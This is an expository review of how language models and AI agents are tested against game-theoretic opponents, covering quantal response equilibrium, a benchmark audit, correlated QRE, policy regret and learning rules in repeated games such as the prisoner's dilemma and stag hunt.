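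The study concludes that larger models reason more deeply, but the evidence from this game is weak. Guesses fell steadily with size only after the study excluded the 3-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter models, leaving four. The 3-billion-parameter model guessed about 0.9 when its parameters were stored in four bits each and about 44.5 when they were stored in eight. Measured from a starting guess of 50, compression changed the result from less than one step of reasoning to ten.

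In the other game, four players each receive 20 tokens in each of ten rounds and decide how many to put into a shared pot. Every token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to each player, so a contributor loses 0.6 tokens per token contributed, while the group gains overall. In the human data, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round. The models' contributions rose on average at every model size, by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens per round. When the prompt announced the final round, the 32-billion-parameter model contributed its usual amount at all but one temperature, whereas people typically cut back.

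When the prompt stated what the others would contribute, the 32-billion-parameter model gave 0.47 to 0.70 tokens more for each extra token from them, close to the human range of 0.5 to 0.7. A test of only this response could have missed that the model's play over ten rounds was not humanlike. Adding a chance to punish other players raised people's final contributions by about 12 tokens but slightly lowered those of the Qwen models.

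The study describes the models as static level-k players, meaning they bring a fixed depth of reasoning to each type of game and don't revise it during play. "Static" fits these results better than "level-k" does. Players at every level above 0 would contribute nothing to the pot if they cared only about their own tokens, so contributions can't indicate a player's level. The pattern may not extend to stronger systems. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* reported that frontier models do defect in the last round of a game with a known end.

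The finding about temperature is the most useful for testers who use language models in place of people. Raising the temperature spread a model's choices around a single answer, but human choices vary largely because people reason differently. Combining several model configurations raised a measure of spread from 0.109 to 0.179, closer to the 0.200 for people, though a similar spread doesn't guarantee a similar mixture of players.

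### Empty answers and a wrong target

Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, rechecked a benchmark they had released earlier that year and withdrew several of its main findings. The data consist of 1,855 interactions among seven language models in four games and an auction. The errors they found could easily occur in other tests of this kind.

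The first was a limit of 1,024 tokens per response. Two models, Kimi K2 and GPT-5-mini, often used all their tokens on hidden reasoning and returned no answer. The program then filled in a fixed move without reporting a problem. In a bluffing game, it did this for 99.5% of Kimi K2's moves and 86% of GPT-5-mini's. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, it recorded a defection for 78% of Kimi K2's moves.

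These substitutions looked like strategic choices by the models. Kimi K2's recorded cooperation fell from 77% to 5% over the game, and the first version of the paper called this drop "strategic defection timing". In the auction, the program substituted the equilibrium bid, so a model that returned nothing appeared to bid perfectly.

The substitute moves also distorted the scores of models that had answered properly. In the bluffing game, easy wins against these moves raised those models' ratings by 43 to 176 points. Ratings spanned 626 points in the original records, but only 136 among the five models with enough valid answers.

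A second error was that the original paper derived its equilibrium target from payoffs that differed from the game's. In each round of the bluffing game, each player receives a private value from 1 to 6, claims that value or a higher one, and sets a threshold for challenging the other's claim. The higher claim earns 3 points, and a tie earns 1 each. If a challenge catches a bluff, the challenger gains 4 points and the bluffer loses 4. If the challenged claim was honest, the challenger loses 2 and the honest player gains 2. The original paper predicted that players with a value of 3 or less would bluff 34% of the time.

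When Pechon-Elkins and Chun solved the game that the models had actually played, they found an equilibrium with this pattern:

- A player with a value of 1 claims 5 or 6, each half the time.
- A player with a value of 2 claims 3 or 4, each half the time.
- A player with a value of 3 or more is honest.

Players with low values therefore bluff two thirds of the time, about twice the original target. We can check the solution using a claim of 6. A player falsely claims 6 in one twelfth of all rounds and truthfully claims it in one sixth, so a third of claims of 6 are bluffs. Challenging one gains 4 points a third of the time and loses 2 points otherwise. The average gain is zero, so the other player has no reason to prefer either challenging the claim or letting it pass.

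The recorded bluffing rate fell to 34%, which the original paper reported as the models converging to within 4% of the target. The rate fell largely because the substitute move is never a bluff. Among real answers, the rate in the last two rounds was 52%.

### A simple rate against QRE

After removing the invalid data, Pechon-Elkins and Chun tested whether λ helps to predict when a language model with a value of 3 or less will bluff. They fitted each prediction method to 70% of the games and scored it on the other 30%, repeating this for five random splits. The simplest method used only the model's own bluffing rate in the games used for fitting.

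The table gives the typical probability (the geometric mean) that each method assigned to the choices in the held-out games. A coin toss would score 50%.

| Language model | Bluffing rate | Model's own rate | Equilibrium rate of two thirds | QRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73% | 54% | 54% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | 54% | 54% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 63% | 52% | 53% | 50% |
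| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29% | 55% | 41% | 50% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11% | 70% | 36% | 50% |

QRE did no better than a coin toss for most of the models. The equilibrium bluffing rate did well only for the three models that happen to bluff about two thirds of the time. The full equilibrium, which also specifies with which values a player should bluff, did badly for all five.

However, the test is stronger evidence against this version of QRE than against quantal response in general. Pechon-Elkins and Chun calculated the utility of each move with the original paper's formula, which uses the wrong payoffs. They also assumed a fixed rule for what each player believes about its opponent, so the model isn't an equilibrium in the usual sense. A better formula might make more accurate predictions.

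It probably wouldn't make the prediction fit Claude Haiku, which bluffed 50% of the time when its value was 1, 82% when it was 2 and 88% when it was 3. Under the real payoffs, a higher value makes an honest claim more profitable and leaves fewer ways to bluff, so a quantal responder facing the same opponents should bluff less as its value rises.

A tester could use the fitted rate as an opponent but, like a script, it would play the same way if the payoffs changed. The held-out data came from further rounds of the same game, so the comparison doesn't show how well either method would predict play in a different game. Predicting play in new games is the main reason for estimating λ from people, and a bluffing rate can't do that.

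### Why λ isn't a rationality score

Pechon-Elkins and Chun now treat a fitted λ as a summary of a model's choices under particular conditions, and they have removed their earlier comparisons with human λ values. One reason is the payoff-scale problem described above, which affects both people and language models.

Another is sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random a language model's output is. A language model gives each possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities with the logit formula, with 1 divided by the temperature in place of a quantal responder's λ. Suppose a model answers the stag hunt with a single word and chooses stag 73% of the time at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, it would choose stag 88% of the time. The λ fitted to its answers would double, although the scores were the same. The relationship is more complicated when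 a model reasons in writing before it answers. Pechon-Elkins and Chun tried four temperatures with Claude Haiku, but ten games at each were too few to show a clear effect.

The assumed utility causes the most striking failure. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the estimated λ was practically zero for all six models with usable data. A λ of zero should mean random play, yet GPT-4o-mini cooperated in 99.5% of its moves. The utility formula usually rates defecting as the better move, and a quantal responder never chooses the worse move more often than the better one, so zero is the closest fit for a player who consistently cooperates. A utility that included concern for the other player's payoff would give a very different λ for the same choices.

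The wording of the prompt also matters. GPT-4o-mini bluffed in 8% of its low-value rounds when the prompt presented the game as a story of claims and challenges, 67% when it gave a formal description, and 65% when it listed only the payoffs. Claude Haiku's rate was 58–59% with all three prompts. Only the story version used the word "bluff" and gave an example of one, so the story itself may not explain the difference. Whatever the cause, an opponent calibrated to GPT-4o-mini under one prompt could poorly represent how the same model plays under another.

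### Correlated quantal response equilibrium

Ordinary QRE may also have the wrong structure for AI opponents. It assumes that players' random choices are independent. *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Zhao, Jain and Subramanian, 2026) proposes a version without this assumption and compares it with ordinary QRE on both human and AI play.

Their starting point is correlated equilibrium, which the economist Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. A mediator picks a combination of actions at random and privately tells each player their own part. It is an equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying. In the stag hunt, the mediator could toss a coin and send both hunters after the stag or both after hares, so that each hunts stag half the time and they always make the same choice.

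Correlated QRE allows some disobedience. For each action a that a player might be told to take, and each alternative b, it requires:

Σ ρ(a, c)·[U(b, c) − U(a, c)] ≤ slack

Here c is what the other players do, ρ(a, c) is the probability of that combination, and U is the player's payoff. The left side is the average gain from switching to b whenever the mediator recommends a. The slack is the largest such gain that players can pass up in the model. Many distributions may satisfy these conditions, so the model uses the one closest to uniform random play. A large enough slack gives uniform random play, and a slack of zero gives an exact correlated equilibrium, so raising the slack has the opposite effect to raising λ.

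With a slack of zero, the model predicts that both hunters hunt stag 43% of the time, both hunt hare 28%, and they mismatch 29%. Each hunter hunts stag 58% of the time, a rate that ordinary logit QRE can't produce at any precision. If two hunters chose stag independently at that rate, they would mismatch 49% of the time.

The extra flexibility comes with more parameters. The main version has a separate slack for every action of every player, so a game with two players and two actions each has four slacks, compared with the single λ in ordinary QRE. The data for such a game are four frequencies that add up to 100%, which leaves only three independent numbers to explain.

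For human play, Zhao and colleagues used twelve games of this size from an experiment that Selten and Chmura published in 2008. In each of the experiment's 108 groups of eight people, four always took one role and four the other, and the experimenters paired them at random for 200 rounds. The data therefore show how experienced players behave, whereas Wright and Leyton-Brown's comparison used initial play.

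Zhao and colleagues measured the error with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect fit. The average error was 0.0040 for correlated QRE, 57% lower than the 0.0093 for ordinary QRE. But both errors are small. Correlated QRE gave the observed outcomes 99.6% of the probability that a perfect fit would give them, compared with 99.1% for ordinary QRE and 92% for Nash equilibrium.

A simpler version of correlated QRE, with one slack for all players and actions, has as many parameters as ordinary QRE, so comparing the two is fairer. Its average error was 0.0072. It fitted better than ordinary QRE in six games, worse in five and equally well in one. So correlation may help, but much of the 57% improvement depends on the additional parameters.

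### 201,600 decisions by language models

Zhao and colleagues then collected 201,600 decisions in the same twelve games from six OpenAI models: GPT-5, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and the mini version of each. They call all six GPT-5.x models, but only GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini belong to that generation. The table shows the probability that each method assigned to the observed outcomes, as a percentage of what a perfect fit would assign.

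| Players | Sets of data | Ordinary QRE | Correlated QRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with people | 12 | 99.1% | 99.6% |
| AI with AI | 432 | 78.5% | 79.0% |
| People with AI (constructed) | 144 | 91.5% | 90.5% |

Both methods describe the language models much less well than they describe people. Chance variation explains little of the gap. With 200 pairs of choices in each AI set, it would typically lower a correct model's figure by less than one percentage point. Experience may explain more, because the people played 200 rounds while the language models made each choice with no history. The human data also average over many individuals, which smooths out unusual habits, whereas each AI set comes from only one or two language models.

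Correlated QRE's small advantage on AI play comes mainly from one game. Without that game, ordinary QRE would be slightly ahead overall, and it fitted better on average in seven of the twelve games. It's also unclear what could have correlated the choices, since the prompts contained no shared signal, no history and no information about which model was on the other side. The researchers formed some of the pairs afterwards from decisions collected separately. The flexible slacks are therefore a more likely reason for the better fit than coordination between the models.

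In further tests with up to seven actions per player, correlated QRE fitted better in 111 of 147 comparisons and ordinary QRE in 24, while the other 12 were too close to call. Correlated QRE had 6 to 14 slacks in these tests. Ordinary QRE did well when GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini played themselves or each other in a three-action game. These pairs played the game's only pure-strategy Nash equilibrium 98–99% of the time, which ordinary QRE can reproduce with a very high λ. In such a game, an equilibrium player would be a better stand-in for these pairs than an opponent with a λ estimated from people.

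Ordinary QRE had an average error 11% lower than correlated QRE on the human-AI results, despite having fewer parameters, but no person played a language model in this study. Zhao and colleagues multiplied how often people chose each action by how often a language model chose each action in the other role. That calculation makes the choices independent, exactly as ordinary QRE assumes. It also leaves out any change in people's behaviour when they know they are playing a machine.

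All of these comparisons used the same data for fitting and scoring. Wright and Leyton-Brown found that a model's rank on the games used to fit it often differed from its rank on held-out games, so a method with four or more parameters needs to be scored on held-out games before a tester relies on it. Zhao and colleagues also fitted every set of data separately, which leaves open whether a λ estimated from people can predict language models. A researcher could test this directly with their data by estimating λ from the human choices in some of the twelve games and using it to predict both people and language models in the others.

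## What goes wrong when the tested agent learns over time?

Researchers estimated the parameters of most of these models from initial play, before people had any feedback to learn from. An opponent built from such data is fixed and plays every round as if it were the first. An agent that meets it fifty times can learn about it, but nothing the agent does in one round changes how the opponent plays in the next.

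That doesn't matter in a game played only once, but in a repeated game it removes one of the main reasons to cooperate, which is that the other player may return the favour or retaliate.

### A repeated prisoner's dilemma

These are common payoffs for one round of the prisoner's dilemma:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Defects | 5 | 1 |

Suppose the test opponent plays the quantal response equilibrium (QRE) of a single round. If the other player cooperates with probability p, cooperating has an expected payoff of 3p and defecting has an expected payoff of 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p. Defecting is therefore better by 1 + p, and at a precision (λ) of 1 the equilibrium solves:

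p = 1 / (1 + exp(1 + p))

The solution is about 0.227, so this opponent has about a 23% chance of cooperating in every round. A second opponent copies the tested agent's last move 90% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. The table gives the average payoff per round to two simple agents, excluding the first round, when the copier has nothing to copy.

| Test opponent | Agent always cooperates | Agent always defects |
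|---|---|---|
| QRE at a precision of 1 | 0.68 | 1.91 |
| Copies the agent's last move 90% of the time | 2.7 | 1.4 |

Constant defection earns nearly three times as much as constant cooperation against the QRE opponent, but cooperation earns nearly twice as much as defection against the copier. If the test is meant to measure reciprocity (answering cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection), the fixed QRE opponent ranks the two agents in the wrong order.

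Adjusting the precision can't correct this, because defecting scores 1 + p more than cooperating for any p. The agent would still score higher by defecting even against a fixed opponent that cooperates exactly as often as people do on average.

The copier changes the ranking because defecting against it lowers the agent's later payoffs. After a run of cooperation, an agent that defects once expects 4.6 in that round instead of 2.7, a gain of 1.9. In the next round the copier cooperates 10% of the time instead of 90%, which lowers the expected payoff of an agent that has gone back to cooperating by 2.4. A single defection therefore raises the agent's total expected payoff only if the chance of another round is below about 79%. If the tester announces the number of rounds, an agent that maximises its own payoff should defect in the last one.

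### Regret when the opponent reacts

Regret also needs a more careful definition once the opponent reacts. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, compare two versions:

External regret = max Σₜ uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, a) − Σₜ uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)

Policy regret = max Σₜ uₜ(a, …, a) − Σₜ uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)

Here uₜ is the agent's payoff in round t, which may depend on all its moves so far, aₜ is its move in that round, and the maximum is over single actions a. External regret leaves the opponent's moves as they were and asks how much more the agent would have earned with a different action. Policy regret asks how much more it would have earned by playing that action from the start, with the opponent reacting to it. Against a fixed opponent, the two are the same. Against the copier, they disagree about which agent played well:

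| Agent | External regret per round | Policy regret per round |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 1.9 | 0 |
| Always defects | 0 | 1.3 |

The constant cooperator has high external regret because defecting against an opponent who cooperates 90% of the time would earn 4.6. The payoff would be that high only if the opponent kept cooperating despite the defections.

Arora and colleagues prove that in some settings, any strategy with low regret by one of the two measures has high regret by the other. In their example, a player whose last two actions were the same gets ½ for repeating that action and 1 for switching. If the last two actions differed, the player gets 0 whatever it does. Every reward of 1 is therefore followed by a 0, and no strategy averages more than ½ in the long run. Repeating one action forever achieves that average, but its external regret grows by ½ each round because, in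 hindsight, switching would have earned 1 in any round.

The conflict disappears in some games between self-interested players. Arora and colleagues show that if both players use learning methods that have low external regret and change their play only gradually, both also have low policy regret. This result doesn't cover the copier, because it reverses its behaviour after a single move.

*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) points out that policy regret compares the agent only with players who repeat one action. This limitation matters if the best alternative would have depended on the opponent's moves. Adaptive regret, a related measure in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (2022), compares the agent with whole strategies from a chosen set, which could include tit-for-tat.

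### The task becomes too simple

Fixed opponents cause three separate problems for an agent that learns. The repeated game becomes a simple estimation task, training or selection can fit the agent to the opponent's quirks, and the agent gets no practice with partners who change.

The agent has to estimate the opponent's probabilities and then keep playing the best response to them. In the prisoner's dilemma, it doesn't need the probabilities, since defecting is the best response to any fixed rate of cooperation. In the stag hunt, it only has to find out whether its partner hunts stag more than 75% of the time. If the true rate is 95%, thirty rounds are almost always enough to tell, and a thousand more add nothing to the test.

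*Search Self-play* (2025) reported this levelling-off in a system where a "proposer" sets search questions and a "solver" answers them. When the researchers trained only the solver, its reward rose quickly to about 0.9 and stayed there. Training both together gave a higher average score on separate tests. Setting questions isn't bargaining, but the solver, like an agent facing a fixed bargainer, soon learned most of what it could from the other side.

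*SPIRAL* (2025) trained language models on tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game. In one version, the opponent was always Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which could respond to moves within a game but did not change from one game to the next. The trained model's win rate rose from 0% after 16 training steps to 37.5% after 128 and 62.5% after 384. *SPIRAL* reports that training against fixed models helped at first and then levelled off, and that it produced smaller gains on reasoning tests than self-play did. Training against an opponent that moved at random, like a quantal responder with a precision of 0, made performance collapse.

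The researchers treat the model's rising win rate against Gemini as a sign that it was exploiting Gemini instead of continuing to learn. They contrast it with self-play, where the win rate stayed between 50% and 53%. These win rates aren't enough to distinguish exploitation from learning, because an improving model would also win more often against a fixed opponent, and a model facing its own version from 16 steps earlier would win about half its games even if it had stopped learning. The smaller gains on other tests are better evidence for the researchers' interpretation.

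### The agent fits the opponent's quirks

An agent that trains with one opponent can learn habits that work only with that opponent. In an ultimatum game over 10 units, a selfish responder with a precision of 0.2 accepts an offer of zero half the time, so a proposer who trains against it learns to offer zero and earns 5 units on average. Another responder has a precision of 1 and values an offer at its own share minus half the gap between the shares. It accepts an offer of zero less than 1% of the time, so the trained proposer would earn about 0.07 units on average, while an offer of 4 would earn 5.72.

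*Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares an agent trained only against a baseline player with one trained by the same method plus self-play. The first agent beat the baseline by an average of 14.5 to 0.1 over 20 matches, a better result than the second agent's. But it lost to the second agent by 14.3 to 0.7, so a tester who used only the baseline as an opponent would have picked the wrong agent.

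Training against one opponent can be a poor way to prepare for that opponent. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), a study of a card game, agents trained by self-play did better against a rule-based player called Smart than agents trained only against Smart. The researchers suggest that Smart kept leading games into similar positions, so agents trained only against it saw too narrow a range of play. The training budget was limited, and longer training might change the result.

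Self-play has a similar weakness, because a copy of the agent is also a narrow choice of opponent. *PillagerBench* (2025), which tests language-model teams in the video game *Minecraft*, had an agent called TactiCrafter play 20 games in a row against a copy of itself. The researchers tested it against other opponents every five games. In one scenario its average points difference improved from −8 to −1.8 after 15 games, but in another, where the opponent's strategy matters more, it fell from 3 to −5.2 after 20. With only three repetitions of each scenario, the exact figures are uncertain. The researchers suggest resetting what the agent has learned about its opponent while keeping what it has learned about how the game works.

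Selection can have the same effect on an agent that doesn't learn during play. Developers who keep whichever version scores highest against the same opponents are fitting the agent to the test. In the prisoner's dilemma, repeated selection against the QRE opponent would favour defectors. Two such defectors would earn 1 each per round, compared with 3 each for two cooperators.

A contest based on Melting Pot suggests that this kind of pressure exists. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) analysed the entries of 23 teams, whose agents faced 51 scenarios that the organisers had held back. Top entries were more likely to score well in scenarios that didn't require cooperation, and some lower-scoring agents showed stronger cooperative abilities. The organisers reported that the winner had hard-coded its behaviour for particular environments.

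This is evidence of fitting to the environments more than to the opponents. *Melting Pot 2.0* keeps the test opponents out of training but assumes that agents already know the environment, so hiding the opponents couldn't prevent fitting to the environments. A test based on behavioural models has the same weakness if it hides the values of λ but always uses the same few games.

### Estimates go stale

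An estimate of a partner's precision, λ, can be right when the agent makes it and wrong later, because people get tired, practise, or change their minds about a partner. Suppose a partner who is sure that the agent will hunt stag has a λ of 3 for 30 rounds, and so hunts stag 95% of the time. The partner then loses concentration, λ falls to 0, and the partner hunts stag half the time. Hunting hare would now earn the agent 1 unit more per round, on average, than hunting stag. If the agent fits a single λ to the partner's whole record, it will keep hunting stag for about 24 more rounds, until the partner's overall share of stag hunts drops below 75%.

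An agent that looked only at the last ten moves would typically switch after about five rounds. But ten moves are a small sample, and with a steady partner who hunts stag 80% of the time, the agent would choose the wrong reply about a third of the time. The agent has to trade speed against reliability, but a fixed opponent tests only reliability. Using the whole record is always better against such an opponent, so the test favours the estimator that will be slowest to notice a real change.

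*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) tested this problem directly by replacing an agent's partner partway through a game. Its system, TALENTS, plays a more demanding version of *Overcooked* with two recipes and timed orders. It first learns to predict the actions of a varied population of artificial cooks and groups their strategies into clusters. It then trains one cook to work with partners from each cluster. With a new partner, it gives each cluster a weight and updates the weights in two steps:

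1. It multiplies each weight by exp(−η·loss), where the loss is larger if the cluster gave the partner's actual move a low probability, and rescales the weights to add up to 1.
2. It takes a small fraction α of the total weight and shares it equally among all the clusters.

The number η controls how quickly the weights change. When η is 1, the first step is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities. The second step, called fixed share, prevents any cluster's weight from falling almost to zero.

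Suppose there are two clusters, and each move by the first partner is twice as likely under cluster A as under cluster B. After 20 moves without sharing, the weights favour A by about a million to one. If a new partner's moves are twice as likely under B, the system needs 21 of them before it favours B. Sharing 2% of the weight after every move reduces that number to six.

In the experiment, the researchers swapped in a partner with different habits at step 1,200, halfway through the episode. They compared TALENTS with a version without the sharing step, which failed to update its belief about the partner and earned less in the second half of the game. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a shorter paper on the same system, explains that this version's bias towards the first partner had become too strong to reverse.

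This is good evidence that an accurate early estimate can do harm later, but the experiment used simulated partners with different strategies, not people or quantal responders whose λ changed. The swap was also sudden, and a gradual change might be harder to detect. In a separate test with 119 people, TALENTS achieved higher team scores than two rival systems. That test didn't include the version without sharing, so we can't tell from it how much tracking changes helped with human partners.

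TALENTS can follow a partner who changes, but it doesn't model how its own actions might cause the change. Li and colleagues leave that to future work and suggest building agents that influence their teammates towards better strategies.

### Why predicting the next move is not enough

To cooperate with the copier, an agent has to understand that its current move affects the copier's next one. Suppose it only predicts the copier's next move and plays the best response. After cooperating, it correctly predicts a 90% chance that the copier will cooperate, and it defects. It then correctly predicts a 10% chance and defects again. Its forecasts are correct in every round, but it ends up earning 1.4 per round when it could have earned 2.7.

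In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, Kang (2026) examines what an agent needs beyond such forecasts. A "reasonably reasoning" agent starts with probabilities for the strategies its opponent might be using and updates them by Bayes' rule. A strategy here is a rule that gives a move, or probabilities of moves, for every possible history of play. The agent may choose badly at first, but its plan for the rest of the game must eventually be close to a best response to its beliefs.

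Language models choose partly at random, so Kang doesn't require an exact best response. In the version he tests, the agent draws one opponent strategy at random, weighted by its current probabilities, and plans its best response to that strategy. With payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, the expected loss from this shortcut is at most the chance that two such draws would pick different strategies. If the agent gives tit-for-tat a probability of 90% and constant defection 10%, the loss is at most 0.18. At 99% and 1%, it is at most about 0.02.

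Kang proves that if all the players reason this way, their play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the remaining repeated game. The proof for this sampling method relies on several assumptions:

- Each agent has a finite list of possible opponent strategies, and the list includes the real one.
- As play continues, the agent becomes practically certain of the real strategy, or of others that would call for the same plan.
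- Everyone sees all past moves.
- The game is not of a type, such as rock-paper-scissors, in which learning and best response can be incompatible.

The first assumption is the hardest to satisfy with a stranger. Kang notes that even an opponent who learns follows a single strategy, because the rule connecting its moves to the history stays the same while the moves change. But the agent's list would have to include that learning rule. The theorem also doesn't limit how long reaching equilibrium can take or guarantee that the equilibrium is a good one, since permanent mutual defection is an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

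Kang proves a weaker result for agents that look only one move ahead, also under assumptions about how well they learn: they eventually reach an equilibrium of the single round, which in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection. A test against a fixed QRE opponent can't distinguish these agents from ones that plan ahead, because both should defect against it and earn 1.91.

Kang then compared three ways of choosing moves, all with the language model Qwen 3.5-27B. The direct method chose an action without explicit reasoning. The next-move method predicted the opponent's action and then responded to it. The planning method inferred the opponent's strategy and simulated how several of its own strategies would do against it. Each method played 20 matches against a copy of itself in each of five games. Each match lasted at least 200 rounds, and from round 200 on it had a 75% chance of continuing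 after each round.

The three methods looked almost equally good when matching any equilibrium counted as a success, even mutual defection. In rounds 190 to 200, all three always matched an equilibrium in every game, except that the direct method never did so in the quality game.

Kang then gave the agents a particular cooperative strategy to aim for and told them to expect the opponent to follow it. When the agents knew the payoffs, the planning method followed the cooperative path in 99.5–100% of the final rounds, and the other two methods never did. The table shows how often each method followed that path in a harder version, where the agents had to learn the payoffs from noisy private observations.

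| Game | Direct | Next move | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two players prefer different meeting points | 0% | 0% | 78.6% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0% | 15.0% | 72.7% |
| Two firms take turns to run promotions | 0% | 3.6% | 75.9% |
| A helper supports someone who may work or shirk | 5.0% | 4.5% | 79.1% |
| A seller chooses quality and a buyer decides whether to buy | 10.0% | 5.0% | 75.0% |

The gap is large and appears in all five games, which supports the argument that cooperation requires looking beyond the next move. The gap is weaker evidence that language models will learn to cooperate with unfamiliar partners. The prompt named the cooperative target, both sides used the same method, and Kang built the lists of strategies to satisfy the theorem's assumptions. Part of the planning also came from the simulation procedure around the model. A test with partners whose strategies were missing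 from the list would show how much the result depends on these conditions.

### Where a fixed opponent is still the right tool

A fixed opponent is appropriate when the tested agent's behaviour can't affect how others treat it later. That is true of one-shot games with strangers and nearly true of large anonymous markets, where no trader is likely to recognise the agent. Regret in its original form is the right score in these cases.

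Tests of inference also benefit from a fixed opponent. If Zhang and Sarkar's opponents had changed level halfway through their 30 recorded moves, an agent might have answered wrongly either because it misread the record or because it gave too much weight to the older half. Repeated play with a fixed opponent can also measure how quickly an agent learns. Against a partner who hunts stag 90% of the time, an agent that hunts hare for ten rounds before switching to stag has a total regret of 6, compared with 1.2 for one that switches after two.

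Fixed opponents can also be useful in training, as long as the agent faces other opponents too. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) trains a poker agent against a changing league of strong players, past versions of itself, and a fixed set of weak players with common human-like faults. The agent practises exploiting the weak players' mistakes, and the other two groups keep it from relying on those mistakes.

A fixed opponent can also serve as a control in a test of reciprocity. Suppose one opponent cooperates 90% of the time whatever the agent does, and another is the copier. An agent that always cooperates will see the same pattern of moves from both, so it can't tell them apart without defecting at least once. After a defection, the copier will usually defect on its next move, while the fixed opponent will usually cooperate again. Against the copier, one defection lowers the agent's total payoff by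 only about 0.5, a gain of 1.9 followed by a loss of 2.4. An agent that maximises its own payoff over a long game should go back to cooperating with the copier and keep defecting against the fixed opponent.

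## Can opponents that learn make a better test?

An opponent that learns can restore the reason to cooperate that a fixed opponent removes, but only if it learns to cooperate more when the other player cooperates. In a prisoner's dilemma, one of the standard models of human learning learns to cooperate less.

### Three learning rules

Models of learning in games usually give each action a score, called its attraction, and update the scores after every round. The player then chooses with the logit formula, using attractions in place of expected payoffs.

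The simplest form of reinforcement learning adds each payoff to the attraction of the action that earned it:

A(a, t) = A(a, t − 1) + u(a, t), if the player chose a in round t

Here u(a, t) is the payoff from action a in round t, and the attractions of the other actions stay the same. The player doesn't need to know anything about its partner, or even that it has one.

In stochastic fictitious play, the player uses its partner's past moves as a forecast and makes a quantal response to it:

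p = (rounds in which the partner hunted stag) / (all rounds so far)

Each action's expected payoff is then the average it would have earned so far. If the partner hunted stag in six of ten rounds, hunting stag would have earned an average of 2.4 per round.

Experience-weighted attraction (EWA), which the economists Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho published in 1999, combines the two:

N(t) = ρ·N(t − 1) + 1

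A(a, t) = [φ·N(t − 1)·A(a, t − 1) + w·u(a, t)] / N(t)

N measures accumulated experience, and φ and ρ control how quickly the past loses influence. The weight w is 1 for the action the player chose and δ, a number from 0 to 1, for the actions it didn't choose. With δ and ρ at 0, φ at 1 and N starting at 1, EWA is the reinforcement rule above. With δ, ρ and φ all at 1, it is stochastic fictitious play.

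The weight δ can determine what a player learns from a round. Suppose a player with no experience hunts hare while its partner hunts stag. It receives 3 but would have received 4 by hunting stag. At a precision of 1, a reinforcement learner then hunts stag 5% of the time in the next round, because only hare has earned it anything. A fictitious-play learner hunts stag 73% of the time, and an EWA learner with a δ of 0.5 does so 27% of the time.

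### Why learning is not enough

In the previous section's prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who expects cooperation with probability p gains 1 + p in the current round by defecting. For a fictitious player with a precision of 1, this means:

P(cooperate) = 1 / (1 + exp(1 + p))

This opponent cooperates 27% of the time when it expects defection and 12% when it expects cooperation, so it cooperates less as the tested agent cooperates more. In the long run, an agent that always cooperates earns 0.36 per round and one that always defects earns 2.08, a wider gap than against the fixed QRE opponent.

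A reinforcement learner can learn to cooperate, but not to retaliate. If it cooperates with a cooperator for the first three rounds, the attraction of cooperating rises to 9. At a precision of 1, it will then defect about once in 8,000 rounds. If the tested agent starts defecting, the learner receives 0 for cooperating, so that attraction stays at 9 and the learner keeps cooperating while the agent receives 5 a round.

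Even this cooperation depends on where zero falls on the payoff scale. If every payoff were 4 lower, cooperating with a cooperator would earn −1 and defecting against one would earn 1, so the same learner would soon stop cooperating. A fictitious player would play as before, because its choices depend only on the differences between payoffs.

To reward cooperation deliberately, the opponent has to value later rounds or follow a reciprocal rule. One way to make it value later rounds is to have it learn about whole strategies. Suppose each round has a 75% chance of leading to another, so a match lasts four rounds on average, and the opponent chooses between tit-for-tat and always defecting. Its expected totals are:

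| | Agent plays tit-for-tat | Agent always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent plays tit-for-tat | 12 | 3 |
| Opponent always defects | 8 | 4 |

At a precision of 1, this opponent chooses tit-for-tat 27% of the time if it is sure the agent always defects, and 98% of the time if it is sure the agent plays tit-for-tat. The payoffs in each round are unchanged, but evidence of cooperation now makes the opponent more cooperative.

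Q-learning, a common method in AI, also takes the future into account by adding to each payoff an estimate of what later rounds will bring, multiplied by a discount factor. *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) simulated pairs of Q-learners and mapped the conditions under which they cooperated, which included the discount factor and the payoff to a lone cooperator, among other things. A tester who builds an opponent this way has to check that it cooperates under the chosen payoffs.

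### Strategies based on the last round

The simpler option is to give the opponent a reciprocal rule directly. Many such rules need only the outcome of the previous round. The table gives the chance that a player cooperates after each outcome.

| Player | Both cooperated | Only the other defected | Only the player defected | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
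| Win-stay, lose-shift | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| People in experiments | 97% | 31% | 33% | 5% |

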